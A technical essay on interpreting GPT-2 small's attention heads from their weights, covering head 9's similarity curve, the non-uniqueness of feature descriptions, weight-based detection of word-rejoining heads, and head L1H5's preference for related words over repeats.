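| "Winnipeg", "Toronto" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| "Winnipeg", "Tunis" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Winnipeg", "violin" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within a category, the score is 3 minus 4 times the cosine similarity, so it falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the similarity rises from 0.5 to 1. Places in the same country get low scores even though the model has no feature for countries. A head with a negative weight on a separate country feature would show the same pattern.

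In the second account, the head gives certain keys high scores for every query, whether or not the words are related, and those keys happen to be moderately similar to most of the vocabulary. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that one favoured token points along a direction d. Every other token has a component of ½ along d, so its cosine similarity with the favoured token is 0.5. Among these other tokens, unrelated pairs might have a similarity of 0.25 and close variants 0.85. If the head multiplies the two tokens' components along d, an ordinary query token gives the favoured token a score of ½ and every other key, including itself, ¼, so the curve again peaks at a similarity of 0.5.

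Something like this could happen in GPT-2 because the average of its token embeddings is far from zero. All queries therefore share a component, and that component's contribution to the score depends almost entirely on the key. For example, head 7 gives " in" a high score with every query token. Such an effect is compatible with the author's description of head 9 as attending to tokens that carry a lot of information and are a certain distance in meaning from the query token.

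The usual way of splitting up the score would not reveal this. Kamoda and colleagues split it into a "comparison term", which depends on both tokens, and a "self-assertion term", which comes from the query bias and depends only on the key. In the second account, the preference for certain keys belongs to the comparison term even though the head does not compare the tokens. O'Desky proves that there is only one way to split a score of this form into a part that depends on both vectors and parts that depend on one, but the proof requires measuring both vectors from zero. Measuring them from the average embedding instead turns some of the comparison term into a key-only term.

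Such a preference is also least likely to cancel out in head 9. The query bias offsets high column averages in most heads, but the hand study found almost no correlation between the two in head 9.

In the third account, several narrow rules together produce the curve. One part of the QK matrix might deal with places and another with sports teams, with no rule for other words. Because the curve is an average, a small share of the pairs can determine its shape. Suppose that 4 per cent of the pairs near 0.5 are two places with a score of 15, another 4 per cent are two teams with a score of 10, and the rest score 0. The average is then 1, as in the first account. The author's examples can't rule this out, because they come mostly from the query tokens whose scores vary most, where a narrow rule would be most visible.

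### What would separate them

The self-rank is evidence against the second and third accounts in their pure forms. If scores depended only on the key, every query token would rank the keys in the same order, and the average self-rank would be exactly the middle rank, 25,129. If the head had rules only for places and teams, most tokens would not rank especially low for themselves, and the average would again be near the middle. Head 9's average of 49,125 requires a penalty on repeats that applies to nearly all tokens. But such a penalty could accompany any of the three mechanisms, so the preference for related words remains unexplained.

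The next step would be to remove the averages from the table and draw the curve again. Each score s_ij is replaced by

s_ij − (average of row i) − (average of column j) + (average of the whole table)

Subtracting the row averages removes differences that have no effect on attention. Subtracting the column averages removes each key's general tendency to score high. The hand study made both adjustments for its picture of head 3's table. If head 9's peak at 0.5 disappeared after them, favoured keys would be the likely cause. The head would still attend to those keys in real text, but not because they were related to the current token.

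If the peak remained, one could draw the curve separately for different kinds of query token, such as places, animals and verbs. The first account predicts a peak wherever the embeddings contain a shared category, while the third predicts one only for the kinds of word that have a rule.

| Measurement | Category rewarded, individuality penalised | Favoured keys | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-rank | Last | Middle | Near the middle |
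| Peak at 0.5 after removing row and column averages | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Peak for query tokens other than places and teams | Present | Present until averages are removed | Absent |

The first account would also need its own test, because it makes a claim about two parts of each embedding. One could define the category part as the average embedding of several hundred places, and the individual part as what remains of each place's embedding after subtracting that average. Because the score is bilinear, it is exactly the sum of four terms: category with category, individual with individual, and two mixed terms. The account predicts that the first term is positive, the second is negative, and the mixed terms are close to zero.

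All of these measurements need only the embeddings and the head's weights. But the last one depends on a hand-picked list of places and assumes that averaging isolates what makes them places. The average would also include anything else that place names share, such as a capital letter and a leading space. Methods that learn features from the query-key scores don't need such a list.

### Why the scores do not determine the features

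Even if every test favoured the first account, more than one description would fit the same QK matrix. Write x for the whole embedding, c + u. Then

c_i · c_j − 2 (u_i · u_j) = 3 (c_i · c_j) − 2 (x_i · x_j) = x_i · x_j − 3 (u_i · u_j)

In the first expression, the head rewards shared categories and penalises shared individuality. In the second, it penalises every kind of similarity but gives a larger reward for a shared category. In the third, it rewards every kind of similarity but gives a larger penalty for shared individuality. The three expressions are identical if embeddings contain only these two parts. If embeddings also contain a third property, such as how formal a word is, sharing it has no effect in the first expression, is penalised in the second and is rewarded in the third. Choosing the right expression therefore requires knowing what else the embeddings contain.

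There is also a more general reason why scores can't identify features. For any invertible matrix B,

W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ = (W_E B) (B⁻¹ W_QK B⁻ᵀ) (W_E B)ᵀ

where B⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of B. The matrix B can rotate, stretch or skew the embedding space, and the new QK matrix compensates exactly. Each choice of B gives different embeddings and a different QK matrix but the same 2.5 billion scores. The token score table therefore never selects the features in which the head should be described. The two versions of the toy model with *cat*, *dog* and *Paris* were an instance of this.

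The same freedom affects the horizontal axis of head 9's curve. In the first account, if B doubles the length of every individual part, the new QK matrix gives individual parts a weight of −½ instead of −2, and all scores stay the same. But two members of a category now have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the peak moves from 0.5 to 0.2. The signs of the two weights don't change. O'Desky cites Sylvester's law of inertia, the general result that a change of coordinates preserves the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix.

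Several papers have raised this problem for cosine similarity in general. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in models, such as recommendation systems, that learn embeddings for users and items from dot products alone. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the effect in two small trained networks by transforming the vectors in a hidden layer and applying the inverse transformation to the classifier that reads them. In a network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average, and each vector kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a network for colour photographs, the similarities changed by 0.05 on average, and the neighbours changed about as much as in the digit network.

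### How much freedom GPT-2 leaves

Cain's result doesn't fully apply to head 9, because Cain transformed vectors that go directly into a linear classifier, whereas GPT-2 normalises its vectors before they reach each head. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that in a model with normalisation layers, the argument no longer works for arbitrary invertible matrices. It still works for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space without changing lengths or angles.

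GPT-2's shared token table leads to the same restriction. If the embeddings become W_E B, the output step must use B⁻¹ W_Eᵀ to produce the same logits. That matrix is the transpose of the new embedding table only if B⁻¹ = Bᵀ, meaning that B is orthogonal.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. LayerNorm complicates this slightly because subtracting the mean singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights and then rotate freely.

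Cosine similarity is therefore better justified for GPT-2's embeddings than the general formula suggests. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes a related argument in reply to the work on users and items, proving that the ambiguity disappears when embeddings must have length 1. GPT-2's stored embeddings don't have to meet this requirement, but LayerNorm has a similar effect before they reach a head. A peak at 0.5 is thus a property of GPT-2 small that no permitted rotation would change. But a rotation can turn any axis into any other, so the model's function still doesn't determine which axes to use to describe head 9.

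Training may nevertheless favour some axes. Position information in GPT-2 small is concentrated in individual coordinates, which would be a strange coincidence if all rotations were equally likely. The hand study suggests that LayerNorm and dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, may together have made this arrangement advantageous. Head 9's preference depends on the meanings of tokens, for which the study found no comparably simple axes.

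*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that any claim about a model's representations should state which changes of coordinates it is meant to hold under. Head 9's self-rank and the high score of "Tunis" for "Winnipeg" stay the same under all of them, because both come from the score table. The peak at 0.5 stays the same under rotation but not under stretching, and a claim that a particular coordinate stands for places does not hold under either.

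Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact even if other weights would compute the same function. They accept this, but reply that it is a fact about that set of weights. Before attributing it to anything more general, researchers must show that it recurs when they retrain the model from other random starting points. The hand study examined one trained model, so it is an open question where the peak would lie in a retrained GPT-2 small.

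The choice of vectors matters too. One might hope to find head 9's categories by looking for clusters among its keys. But any invertible transformation of the keys leaves the scores unchanged if the queries compensate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are not properties of the model's function. They give a measure that avoids the problem, in which two keys count as close if queries tend to give them similar scores:

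d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries q of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)²

If we applied the measure to head 9 with one query for each vocabulary token, it would compare two columns of the score table, leaving aside position and biases. It would show whether the head treats Canadian cities alike, regardless of the choice of coordinates. But a group of cities found this way could still reflect a category feature, a country feature or a rule that applies only to places.

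The problem extends beyond attention heads. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found, at every stage of the analysis, several valid answers to what algorithm a network uses and which parts of the network carry it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to write a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, but other sets of features can describe the same vectors. The question of whether there is only one valid answer will also arise for L1H5, which attends to related words but not to repeats, and for a head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to whatever does not belong.

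### Whether the table is already an explanation

One could object that the complete score table leaves nothing to explain. It gives head 9's token-with-token score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, and together with the other five terms, it determines the head's attention pattern for any text. On this view, "category" and "individuality" are only convenient names for regions of the table, and the question of which description is correct has no answer beyond the scores.

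The objection is right about predicting what head 9 attends to. None of the three accounts could improve on the table, and a summary would usually be less accurate. The identity with B also supports part of the objection, because the scores alone can't establish that any set of axes is correct.

But the table doesn't show how the model produces the scores. Its 2.5 billion entries come from the embeddings and just two 768 by 64 matrices, which hold 98,304 numbers, so the head can't store a separate score for each pair of tokens. It must rely on properties that many tokens share, and the table doesn't identify those properties.

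The accounts also predict different results for vectors outside the table. One could shift "Winnipeg" from Canada towards Tunisia, as the hand study did with "Merkel" and Germany, and use the result as head 9's query. If the head penalises places that share a country, its scores for Canadian cities should rise and those for Tunisian cities should fall. If it only favours certain keys, their order should hardly change. The calculation is easy because the QK matrix gives a score for any vector. Finding a shift that changes only the country is difficult because it requires knowing how the embedding space represents countries.

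## Finding heads that rejoin split words from the weights alone

The hand study of head 9 started with lists of high-scoring tokens and looked for a description that fitted them. Kamoda and colleagues studied the same twelve heads but started with a hypothesis about what the early layers of a language model do. They worked out what the hypothesis implies for the token score table, then measured how well each head matched. The measurement requires the model's weights and a count of which tokens follow which in ordinary text, but it doesn't require running the model.

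### Why a model has to rejoin words

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece has the meaning of the whole word. Because of the causal mask, the model first has access to both pieces at "tarian". Researchers call joining such pieces detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to 2022 work by Elhage and others, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian". Later researchers extended the idea to multi-word names, such as "Beats Music", and proposed that the early layers turn tokens into an "inner vocabulary" of words and names that later layers use.

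Earlier evidence for heads that rejoin split words came from running models on chosen inputs. To find out how much of it they could confirm from the weights alone, Kamoda and colleagues looked for heads that give high scores both to tokens that belong with the current one and to tokens near it in the text. The six-term expansion of the attention score separates these two effects.

### Scoring the tokens that could come before

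To test the first requirement, they fixed the current token and computed its token-with-token score against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", " sap" scores highest in heads 4 and 7, making " sapiens", and "Al" scores second highest in head 7, making "Aliens". For "tarian", "Liber" scores highest in head 4, making "Libertarian". The same heads also join whole words. In head 7, " North" scores highest for " Korea", and " Albert" scores highest for " Einstein".

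These are selected examples, so the authors also evaluated the whole table using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Area under ROC curve* illustrates it with heart disease. If every patient who has the disease is paired with every patient who does not, the AUROC is the proportion of pairs in which the sick patient received the higher predicted risk. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

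For a head, the right answers are the tokens that really do come before the current one. Suppose the vocabulary had only five candidates for the place before "iens", with these invented numbers:

| Candidate | Head's score | Times it precedes "iens" |
|---|---|---|
| " sap" | 9 | 8 |
| " blue" | 7 | 0 |
| "Al" | 5 | 2 |
| " the" | 3 | 0 |
| "Tok" | 1 | 0 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. " sap" outscores all three wrong answers and "Al" outscores two, so the plain AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Kamoda and colleagues weight the right answers by how often they occur. " sap" accounts for 8 of the 10 occurrences, so the weighted AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.93. They count occurrences in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text.

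For the real "iens", Kamoda and colleagues report 0.90 in head 7 and 0.57 in head 1. They then averaged over every possible current token. The table below lists the averages next to the labels from the hand catalogue.

| Head | Average AUROC | Label in the hand catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | Completing split words |
| 11 | 0.81 | Perhaps context |
| 6 | 0.79 | Completing unusual names and code |
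| 0 | 0.73 | Context |
| 4 | 0.69 | Completing split words |
| 3 | 0.63 | Completing split words |
| 10 | 0.62 | Same token |
| 2 | 0.55 | Context |
| 8 | 0.44 | Context |
| 1 | 0.40 | Same token |
| 9 | 0.40 | A group of its own |
| 5 | 0.29 | Same token |

A value below 0.5 means the head tends to score real predecessors lower than other tokens. Kamoda and colleagues connect low values with the bright diagonal in a picture of head 1's table, where each token scores highest with itself, but the diagonal can't be the direct cause. It affects only one of the 50,257 keys in each row, so it can barely change that row's AUROC unless the token often follows itself. The low value must come from the rest of the row, and one likely reason is that heads 1 and 5 also favour tokens similar to the current one, which are seldom adjacent to it in text.

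### Favouring the nearest tokens

The second requirement concerns position. The term that depends only on the key's position rises almost in a straight line, as the hand study also found. Kamoda and colleagues compare it to ALiBi's built-in distance penalty, though GPT-2 learned its version from data. The term that pairs the two positions is wave-shaped, but its values also rise close to the looking position.

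The wave is still visible in the sum of the two, but it almost vanishes after softmax. If a distant crest lies 40 points below the nearest tokens, GPT-2's division by 8 reduces the difference to 5, and each token at the crest gets about 1/148 as much attention as one nearby.

The authors then compared this prediction with attention in real text at position 500. Head 7 roughly followed the curve computed from position alone, except that it gave extra attention to the token just before the current one, as a head for rejoining words should. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *言語モデルのパラメータから探る Detokenizationメカニズム*, a Japanese conference version of the study, attribute this difference to the token scores, which the position curve leaves out. Head 1 did not follow its position curve at all and attended mostly to the current token. Its token scores range from about −50 to 100, while its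 position scores cover only about 40 points, so an exact match outweighs any difference in distance.

### What the scale in LayerNorm changes

Many analyses of weights ignore LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, and the hand study replaced it with averages. Kamoda and colleagues kept it exactly. For a vector x with d = 768 entries, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = (x / σ(x)) (I − (1/d) 1ᵀ1) diag(γ) + β

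Here σ(x) is the standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero), I is the identity matrix, 1 is a row of ones, and γ and β are the learned weights and biases. The first bracket after the division subtracts the mean. Folding the fixed steps into the head, as the six-term expansion does, gives

W_Q′ = (I − (1/d) 1ᵀ1) diag(γ) W_Q  and  b_Q′ = β W_Q + b_Q

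The key and value matrices change in the same way. LayerNorm then reduces to x / σ(x), and keeping this step leads to two findings that a table of raw products would not show.

Rare tokens have longer embeddings, so a head could have used length to detect them. Dividing each token embedding by its standard deviation reduces the variance of the lengths from 0.19 to 0.00. After the division, the key-token term still has a rank correlation with token frequency of −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so both heads lean towards rare tokens. The embeddings must therefore also encode frequency in their direction. The Redwood notes listed embedding length as one of three possible markers of frequency but left the question open. For heads in the first layer, length is now the least likely of the three.

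In a real input, LayerNorm acts on the sum of a token and a position embedding, so the equalising is not quite complete. But the variance of the position embeddings is almost constant, and the average covariance between the two embeddings is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. The small covariance also supports the hand study's assumption that the two variances add.

The other finding concerns the first position in a text, where the position embedding has an exceptionally large variance. The score for this position is negative before it is divided by σ. A larger σ brings it closer to zero, which raises it relative to the others. For example, a score of −5 becomes about −31 with a σ of 0.16, but about −6 with a σ five times as large. After the division by 8, the second score gives about 23 times as much attention as the first. Without the division by σ, one would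 predict that heads avoid the first position.

Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then switch in LayerNorm that raises the score if the key is at the first position. They connect it with attention sinks, tokens that receive attention not needed elsewhere. Other researchers had found that in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the value vector of the first token in a text is 19.4 times smaller than average, so attending to it copies very little. In longer texts, nearby tokens come to score higher than the first position, and the sink may no longer matter. The arithmetic explains the high score, but its purpose is an interpretation, since Kamoda and colleagues did not change the variance and observe what the model did.

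The last position, number 1,023, is odd too. Its embedding has an unusually small variance, and as a query it gives all positions nearly the same score in the position-with-position term. Kamoda and colleagues suspect this position was undertrained, because the model never had to predict a token after it.

### Two labellings of the same heads

The AUROC values mostly agree with the hand catalogue. The summary in *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* groups heads 3, 4, 6 and 7 as heads that complete words or other units. If we pair each of these with each of the other eight heads, the word completer has the higher AUROC in 27 of the 32 pairs. The test therefore predicts the hand label with an AUROC of 0.84, by the same definition as before. In the five exceptions, head 11 ranks above heads 3, 4 and 6, and head 0 ranks above heads 3 and 4.

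Position accounts for part of this. In Kamoda and colleagues' plots for position 500, the position terms alone would give some nearby token about a fifth of the attention or more in heads 3, 4 and 7. The most any token would get is about 2 per cent in head 11 and about 4 per cent in head 0. Gibson likewise found that head 11 attends almost evenly to the whole text. Such a head could score every word beginning correctly and still join neighbouring pieces poorly, because it would also attend to hundreds of other tokens. Kamoda and colleagues' own hypothesis requires a head to favour both related tokens and nearby ones. Together, these requirements favour heads 3, 4 and 7, much as the hand catalogue does, and head 7 ranks clearly first.

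The AUROC also counts the whole ranking, whereas the hand catalogue is based on the highest-scoring keys, which softmax favours. Suppose a head always ranks the most common predecessor first and orders everything else at random. If that predecessor accounts for 30 per cent of the occurrences, the AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, close to head 3's 0.63. A head that scatters all real predecessors evenly over the top 40 per cent of the vocabulary would have an AUROC of about 0.8, close to head 11's 0.81, but some 20,000 tokens share that part of the ranking, so the right one is rarely near the top. Someone reading lists of the top keys would call the first head an excellent word completer and find nothing in the second.

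The hand labels and the AUROC also differ in which current tokens they cover. The hand labels are based mainly on the tokens whose scores vary most, and in heads 3, 4 and 7 many of these are word endings. The AUROC averages over the entire vocabulary, including thousands of complete words that need no rejoining. For complete words, it measures whether a head favours words that commonly come before them. Averaging only over tokens that continue a word would test the hand labels more directly.

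Counting only adjacent pairs may disadvantage head 3 as well. When the current token is " century", head 3 gives its highest score to " 19". In "19th century" the token "th" comes between them, which is why they were at positions 88 and 90 in the hand study's example. The head therefore gets little credit for a correct match.

Both labellings come from the same embeddings and weights, so their disagreement comes from which entries of the table each method used and how it condensed them. Agreement between them is also weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measurements would be, because a peculiarity of the embeddings that raises the scores of certain tokens can affect both.

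A head may also need more than one label. Head 10, catalogued as a same-token head, ranks " potassium" second and " sodium" third for " chloride", and head 1 ranks " Barack" third for " Obama". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimated how common such mixtures are by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. For each of the 144 heads, an annotator examined the ten features most strongly attributed to it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two things. The estimate concerns outputs rather than scores, and ten features per head is a small sample, but it makes it less surprising that there is disagreement over whether head 11 completes words *or* tracks context.

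### What a high value leaves open

A head could get close to an AUROC of 0.88 by giving common tokens high scores, even if its weights held no information about which tokens belong together. Suppose the most common tenth of the vocabulary makes up 80 per cent of all text, and a head always scores those tokens above the rest, whatever the current token is, with random order within each group. A common predecessor then outranks 95 per cent of the vocabulary on average, and a rare one outranks 45 per cent. If predecessors occur at the same frequencies as tokens in the text overall, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85.

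Kamoda and colleagues do not report a baseline of this kind, but head 7's high score for " in", which begins few split words, suggests that it matters. The AUROC also leaves out the key-token term, which offsets such general preferences in heads 7 and 11, so part of the effect it measures in these heads may disappear from their full scores. General preferences can't fully explain the results, because the same cancellation occurs in heads 2 and 8, whose values are only 0.55 and 0.44. The examples for "iens" and " Korea" are also too specific for frequency to explain.

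A simple control would be to swap the rows, ranking the possible predecessors of "iens" by the scores that head 7 gives them for " Jackson". If the AUROC stayed near 0.90, frequency would explain most of the original result. If it fell to 0.5, the head's scores would have to reflect which tokens go with "iens" in particular.

Even if head 7 passed the test, the AUROC would not show whether it stores the pairs individually or through a shared property. For "ation", the Japanese version lists " dict", " Fabric", " coron", "valid" and "Gener" among head 7's eight highest-scoring keys. These have little meaning in common, but all of them can take the ending. The embeddings might contain a property such as "stem that takes -ation", which the head matches with the ending. One such property would cover hundreds of words. "Tok" and "yo" look more like a pair that the model has to learn individually.

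Stems that could take "-ation" but hardly ever do in the training text would help show whether a head uses a shared property or stores individual pairs. The head should score them high only if it uses a shared property. For " chloride", head 7 ranks " aluminum" first and " sodium" seventh, though sodium chloride is table salt and surely the more familiar phrase. A head that stored pairs by frequency would probably rank " sodium" above " aluminum", so the order is faint evidence that head 7 uses a general property of metals or chemicals.

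Some of the information might be in the embeddings rather than the head. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so to predict "iens" after " sap" it needs a final vector at " sap" that has a large dot product with the embedding of "iens". That vector starts out as the embedding of " sap", so training could have made the embeddings of frequent neighbours match in some way before any head compares them. Computing the AUROC from plain dot products, and again with random QK matrices, would give a rough measure of how much the head adds. For word completion, as for head 9, what counts as the head's mechanism depends on what the embedding space already contains.

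### Whether attention does the joining

A high score means that a head would look at the right piece, but not that the model then forms the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the joining itself by intervening in running models. They split words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "poor" (into " po" and "or") and "error" (into " err" and "or"). They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error".

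They then copied single internal vectors from a successful run into a failed one. For pairs that share their last piece, like these two, replacing the attention output of layer 1 at "or" closed 53 per cent of the gap towards the successful word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", the same replacement closed 1 per cent, but replacing the output of that layer's MLP closed 53 per cent. Attention thus carries the identity of the previous piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. The signal from attention is faint, since the outputs of the three most important heads have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word.

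Almost all of attention's effect came through the value vectors, which carry the content that a head copies. Replacing queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference. This limits what a token score table can explain about rejoining, because the table describes only queries and keys. But the inputs contained only a start marker and the two pieces, so the heads had few tokens to choose between. In a long text, a head must first find the right piece among hundreds of tokens, so the scores should matter more.

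The first layers also seem to contribute less to rejoining split words in GPT-2's larger versions. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole residual stream at the last piece after layer 1, they closed 60.5 per cent of the gap in Llama 2 7B but only 2.3 per cent in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which did not reach 80 per cent until layer 7. All five models with learned position embeddings were similarly slow. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but did not test, that such models need several layers to identify the previous token. However, head 7 in the first layer of GPT-2 small already favours the nearest tokens. A low figure also doesn't prove that the early layers contribute nothing, because later layers can still read the unchanged first piece and overwrite what the replacement added.

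Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization continues beyond the first layer, but suggest that the first layer may contain the main mechanism in a model with only twelve. They also do not explain how a head that favours near tokens stops doing so when the current token is already a complete word. Busigin and Pinter's experiment did not include GPT-2 small. Repeating it on that model, with heads 3, 4 and 7 switched off one at a time, would measure how much the preferences in the score table contribute to forming a word.

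## A GPT-2 head that attends to related words but not to repeats

One layer above head 9, GPT-2 small has another head that favours related words over copies of the current token. Its categories are easier to recognise: in L1H5, "cat" attends to "dog" and "red" attends to "blue". Migliarini studied this head in 2025 as a project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. After examining its attention patterns on hundreds of sequences, Migliarini described its behaviour with three rules:

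1. A token attends to other tokens of its own category. For example, "Monday" attends to "Tuesday" and "Friday".
2. A token doesn't attend to itself or to earlier copies of itself.
3. If no other token of its category has appeared, it attends to the marker that opens the text.

The rules held for colours, days, months, numbers and names, and even for verbs and logical operators. The third rule distinguishes L1H5 from the first-layer heads, which usually attend to the current token when there is no match. In L1H5, the start marker must score higher than the current token and unrelated words, but lower than another member of the category.

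In the survey that estimated how many of GPT-2 small's heads do more than one thing, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had already labelled L1H5 as dealing with succession or pairs. It was one of only 14 heads whose ten main features were all closely related. Their label and Migliarini's description both fit "Monday" and "Tuesday", but only Migliarini's, which is broader, fits "cat" and "horse".

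### Scoring attention on shuffled words

To test the rules, Migliarini took words from hand-picked categories and shuffled them into prompts. After the start marker, one prompt begins "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat purple" and continues with "sheep", the numbers 69 and 32, and then "happy", "horse" and "angry". Under the rules, the last "purple" should attend to the two copies of "blue", but not to "cat" or the other copies of "purple".

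Let M be a table with a 1 wherever the rules predict attention and a 0 everywhere else, and let A be the table of the head's attention weights. The share of attention that token q gives to its expected targets is then

P_q = Σ_k M_qk A_qk

A head that followed the rules perfectly would have P_q = 1. Migliarini measured the distance from this ideal with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal distribution gives 1 to the expected tokens and 0 to the rest, while the head gives them P_q and 1 − P_q. The second term of the divergence is zero, which leaves

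1 × ln(1/P_q) = −ln P_q

The head's score is the average of this quantity over the set Q of query tokens:

L = −(1/|Q|) Σ_q ln P_q

A lower score means a better match. A share of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, a share of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a share of 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few tokens with badly misplaced attention can add more to the score than many tokens with well-placed attention. When Migliarini compared all the heads in the model, L1H5 had by far the lowest score.

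This score depends more on matching categories than on avoiding repeats. In the prompt above, ten of the fifteen words have an earlier partner from their category. On those ten, a head that spread its attention evenly over every available position would score 1.88. A head that attended evenly to all members of the category, including the current token and its copies, would score 0.63. Matching categories therefore accounts for two thirds of the distance from even attention to a perfect score, and avoiding repeats accounts for the remaining third. The attention patterns themselves are better evidence that the head avoids repeats.

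The other five words have no earlier partner, so either their expected target must be the start marker or the average must leave them out. Otherwise, their share would be zero and the score would be infinite.

### Which inputs the head needs

Four components contribute to the vectors that L1H5 compares: the token embeddings, the position embeddings, the attention heads of layer 0, and the first MLP, MLP0. Migliarini tested each with mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average across tokens. This removes the differences between tokens but keeps the part of the output they share, which later components may depend on. Setting the output to zero would also remove the shared part.

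Averaging the position embeddings or the output of layer-0 attention had almost no effect on the score. The score did depend on the token embeddings, MLP0, and the path that carries the token embedding around MLP0 unchanged.

Heads 1 and 5 of layer 0 attend to earlier copies of the current token, so L1H5 could in principle detect repeats from what those heads write. Averaging their output erases that information, but L1H5 still attended to related words and not to repeats, which rules out this explanation. Migliarini concluded that the avoidance must come from the way the model represents the tokens themselves.

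If we leave LayerNorm aside and write a_i for the output of layer-0 attention, the vector that reaches L1H5 at position i is

e_i + p_i + a_i + MLP0(e_i + p_i + a_i)

Dropping the position and attention terms gives the processed embedding:

E = W_E + MLP0(W_E)

E has one row for each token in the vocabulary. MLP0 treats each position separately, so anyone with the weights can compute E once and use it for every text. The token score table, which the first section limited to layer 0, then has a counterpart for this layer-1 head:

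E W_QK Eᵀ

The ablations support this shortcut but don't prove it. They replaced the position and attention terms with averages, whereas E omits them. An average added to every query can still make the head favour certain keys, and it can also change what MLP0 computes. The ablations also removed only one component at a time, so they would miss a case where either component could make up for the loss of the other. The score table is a partial check because it omits both terms and still shows the same pattern as the head's attention.

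The prompts are so short that a moderate preference for nearby tokens would hardly show. With a slope like that of head 0 in layer 0, the distance penalty would be only about 0.8 points over 14 positions but more than 28 over 500. The score also adds up the attention on all expected tokens, so it can't show whether "purple" attends more to the nearer "blue". The evidence that L1H5 ignores position is therefore stronger for short lists than for long texts.

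Layer-0 attention also has little useful information to add in shuffled lists. In ordinary text, layer 0 combines the pieces of split words and gathers context, which could help distinguish "orange" the colour from "orange" the fruit. The processed embedding E has only one vector for both, so it can't show whether L1H5 distinguishes them in a sentence.

More generally, a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for viewing attention heads. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, known from earlier work for measuring the width of a line of text, also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776 and between the pieces of long words. If L1H5 had a second behaviour like this, word lists would not reveal it. In their survey, Kissane and colleagues looked for features without starting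 from a list of categories and still found a single theme in what L1H5 writes, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The score table and its clusters

For selected categories, the table computed from E shows the first two rules. Scores are high within a block of related words, such as the colours, but low on the diagonal, where each token is scored against itself. L1H5 also avoids variants of the same word. The ten highest-scoring keys for "red" are all spellings of four other colours, and eight of them are versions of "green" or "blue". None is a variant of "red" with a capital letter, a leading space or all capitals. Similarly, "east" doesn't attend to "East", "Eastern" or "eastern".

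Migliarini then looked beyond the hand-picked categories by grouping 3,000 common English tokens with the Leiden algorithm. The algorithm treats tokens as points in a network, linked more strongly when their attention scores are higher, and looks for groups whose members are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest. Migliarini found the groups surprisingly coherent, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to the categories in the prompts.

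The clusters are weaker evidence about what L1H5 itself contributes. Embeddings of related words already lie close together, so many heads might produce sensible groups from them. Running the algorithm on the cosine similarities of E, without any QK matrix, would show how much of the grouping is already present in the embeddings. The clusters also don't test whether the head avoids repeats. "Red" and "RED" can end up in the same group because both have strong links to "green" and "blue", even if their link to each other is weak.

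### A peak at 0.95

Migliarini also plotted L1H5's average score against the cosine similarity of the two processed embeddings. The curve peaks at about 0.95 and falls as the similarity approaches 1, as one would expect if the head attends to closely related tokens but not to repeats. Most pairs have a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9, so the peak depends on few pairs and is less certain than the rest of the curve. Some of those pairs may be leftover machine-readable strings, as at the top of head 9's curve.

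Head 9's curve peaks near 0.5. This peak isn't directly comparable to L1H5's, because head 9's curve uses the raw token embeddings, while L1H5's uses E. The difference between the peaks therefore doesn't show that head 9 attends to loosely related words and L1H5 to near-synonyms.

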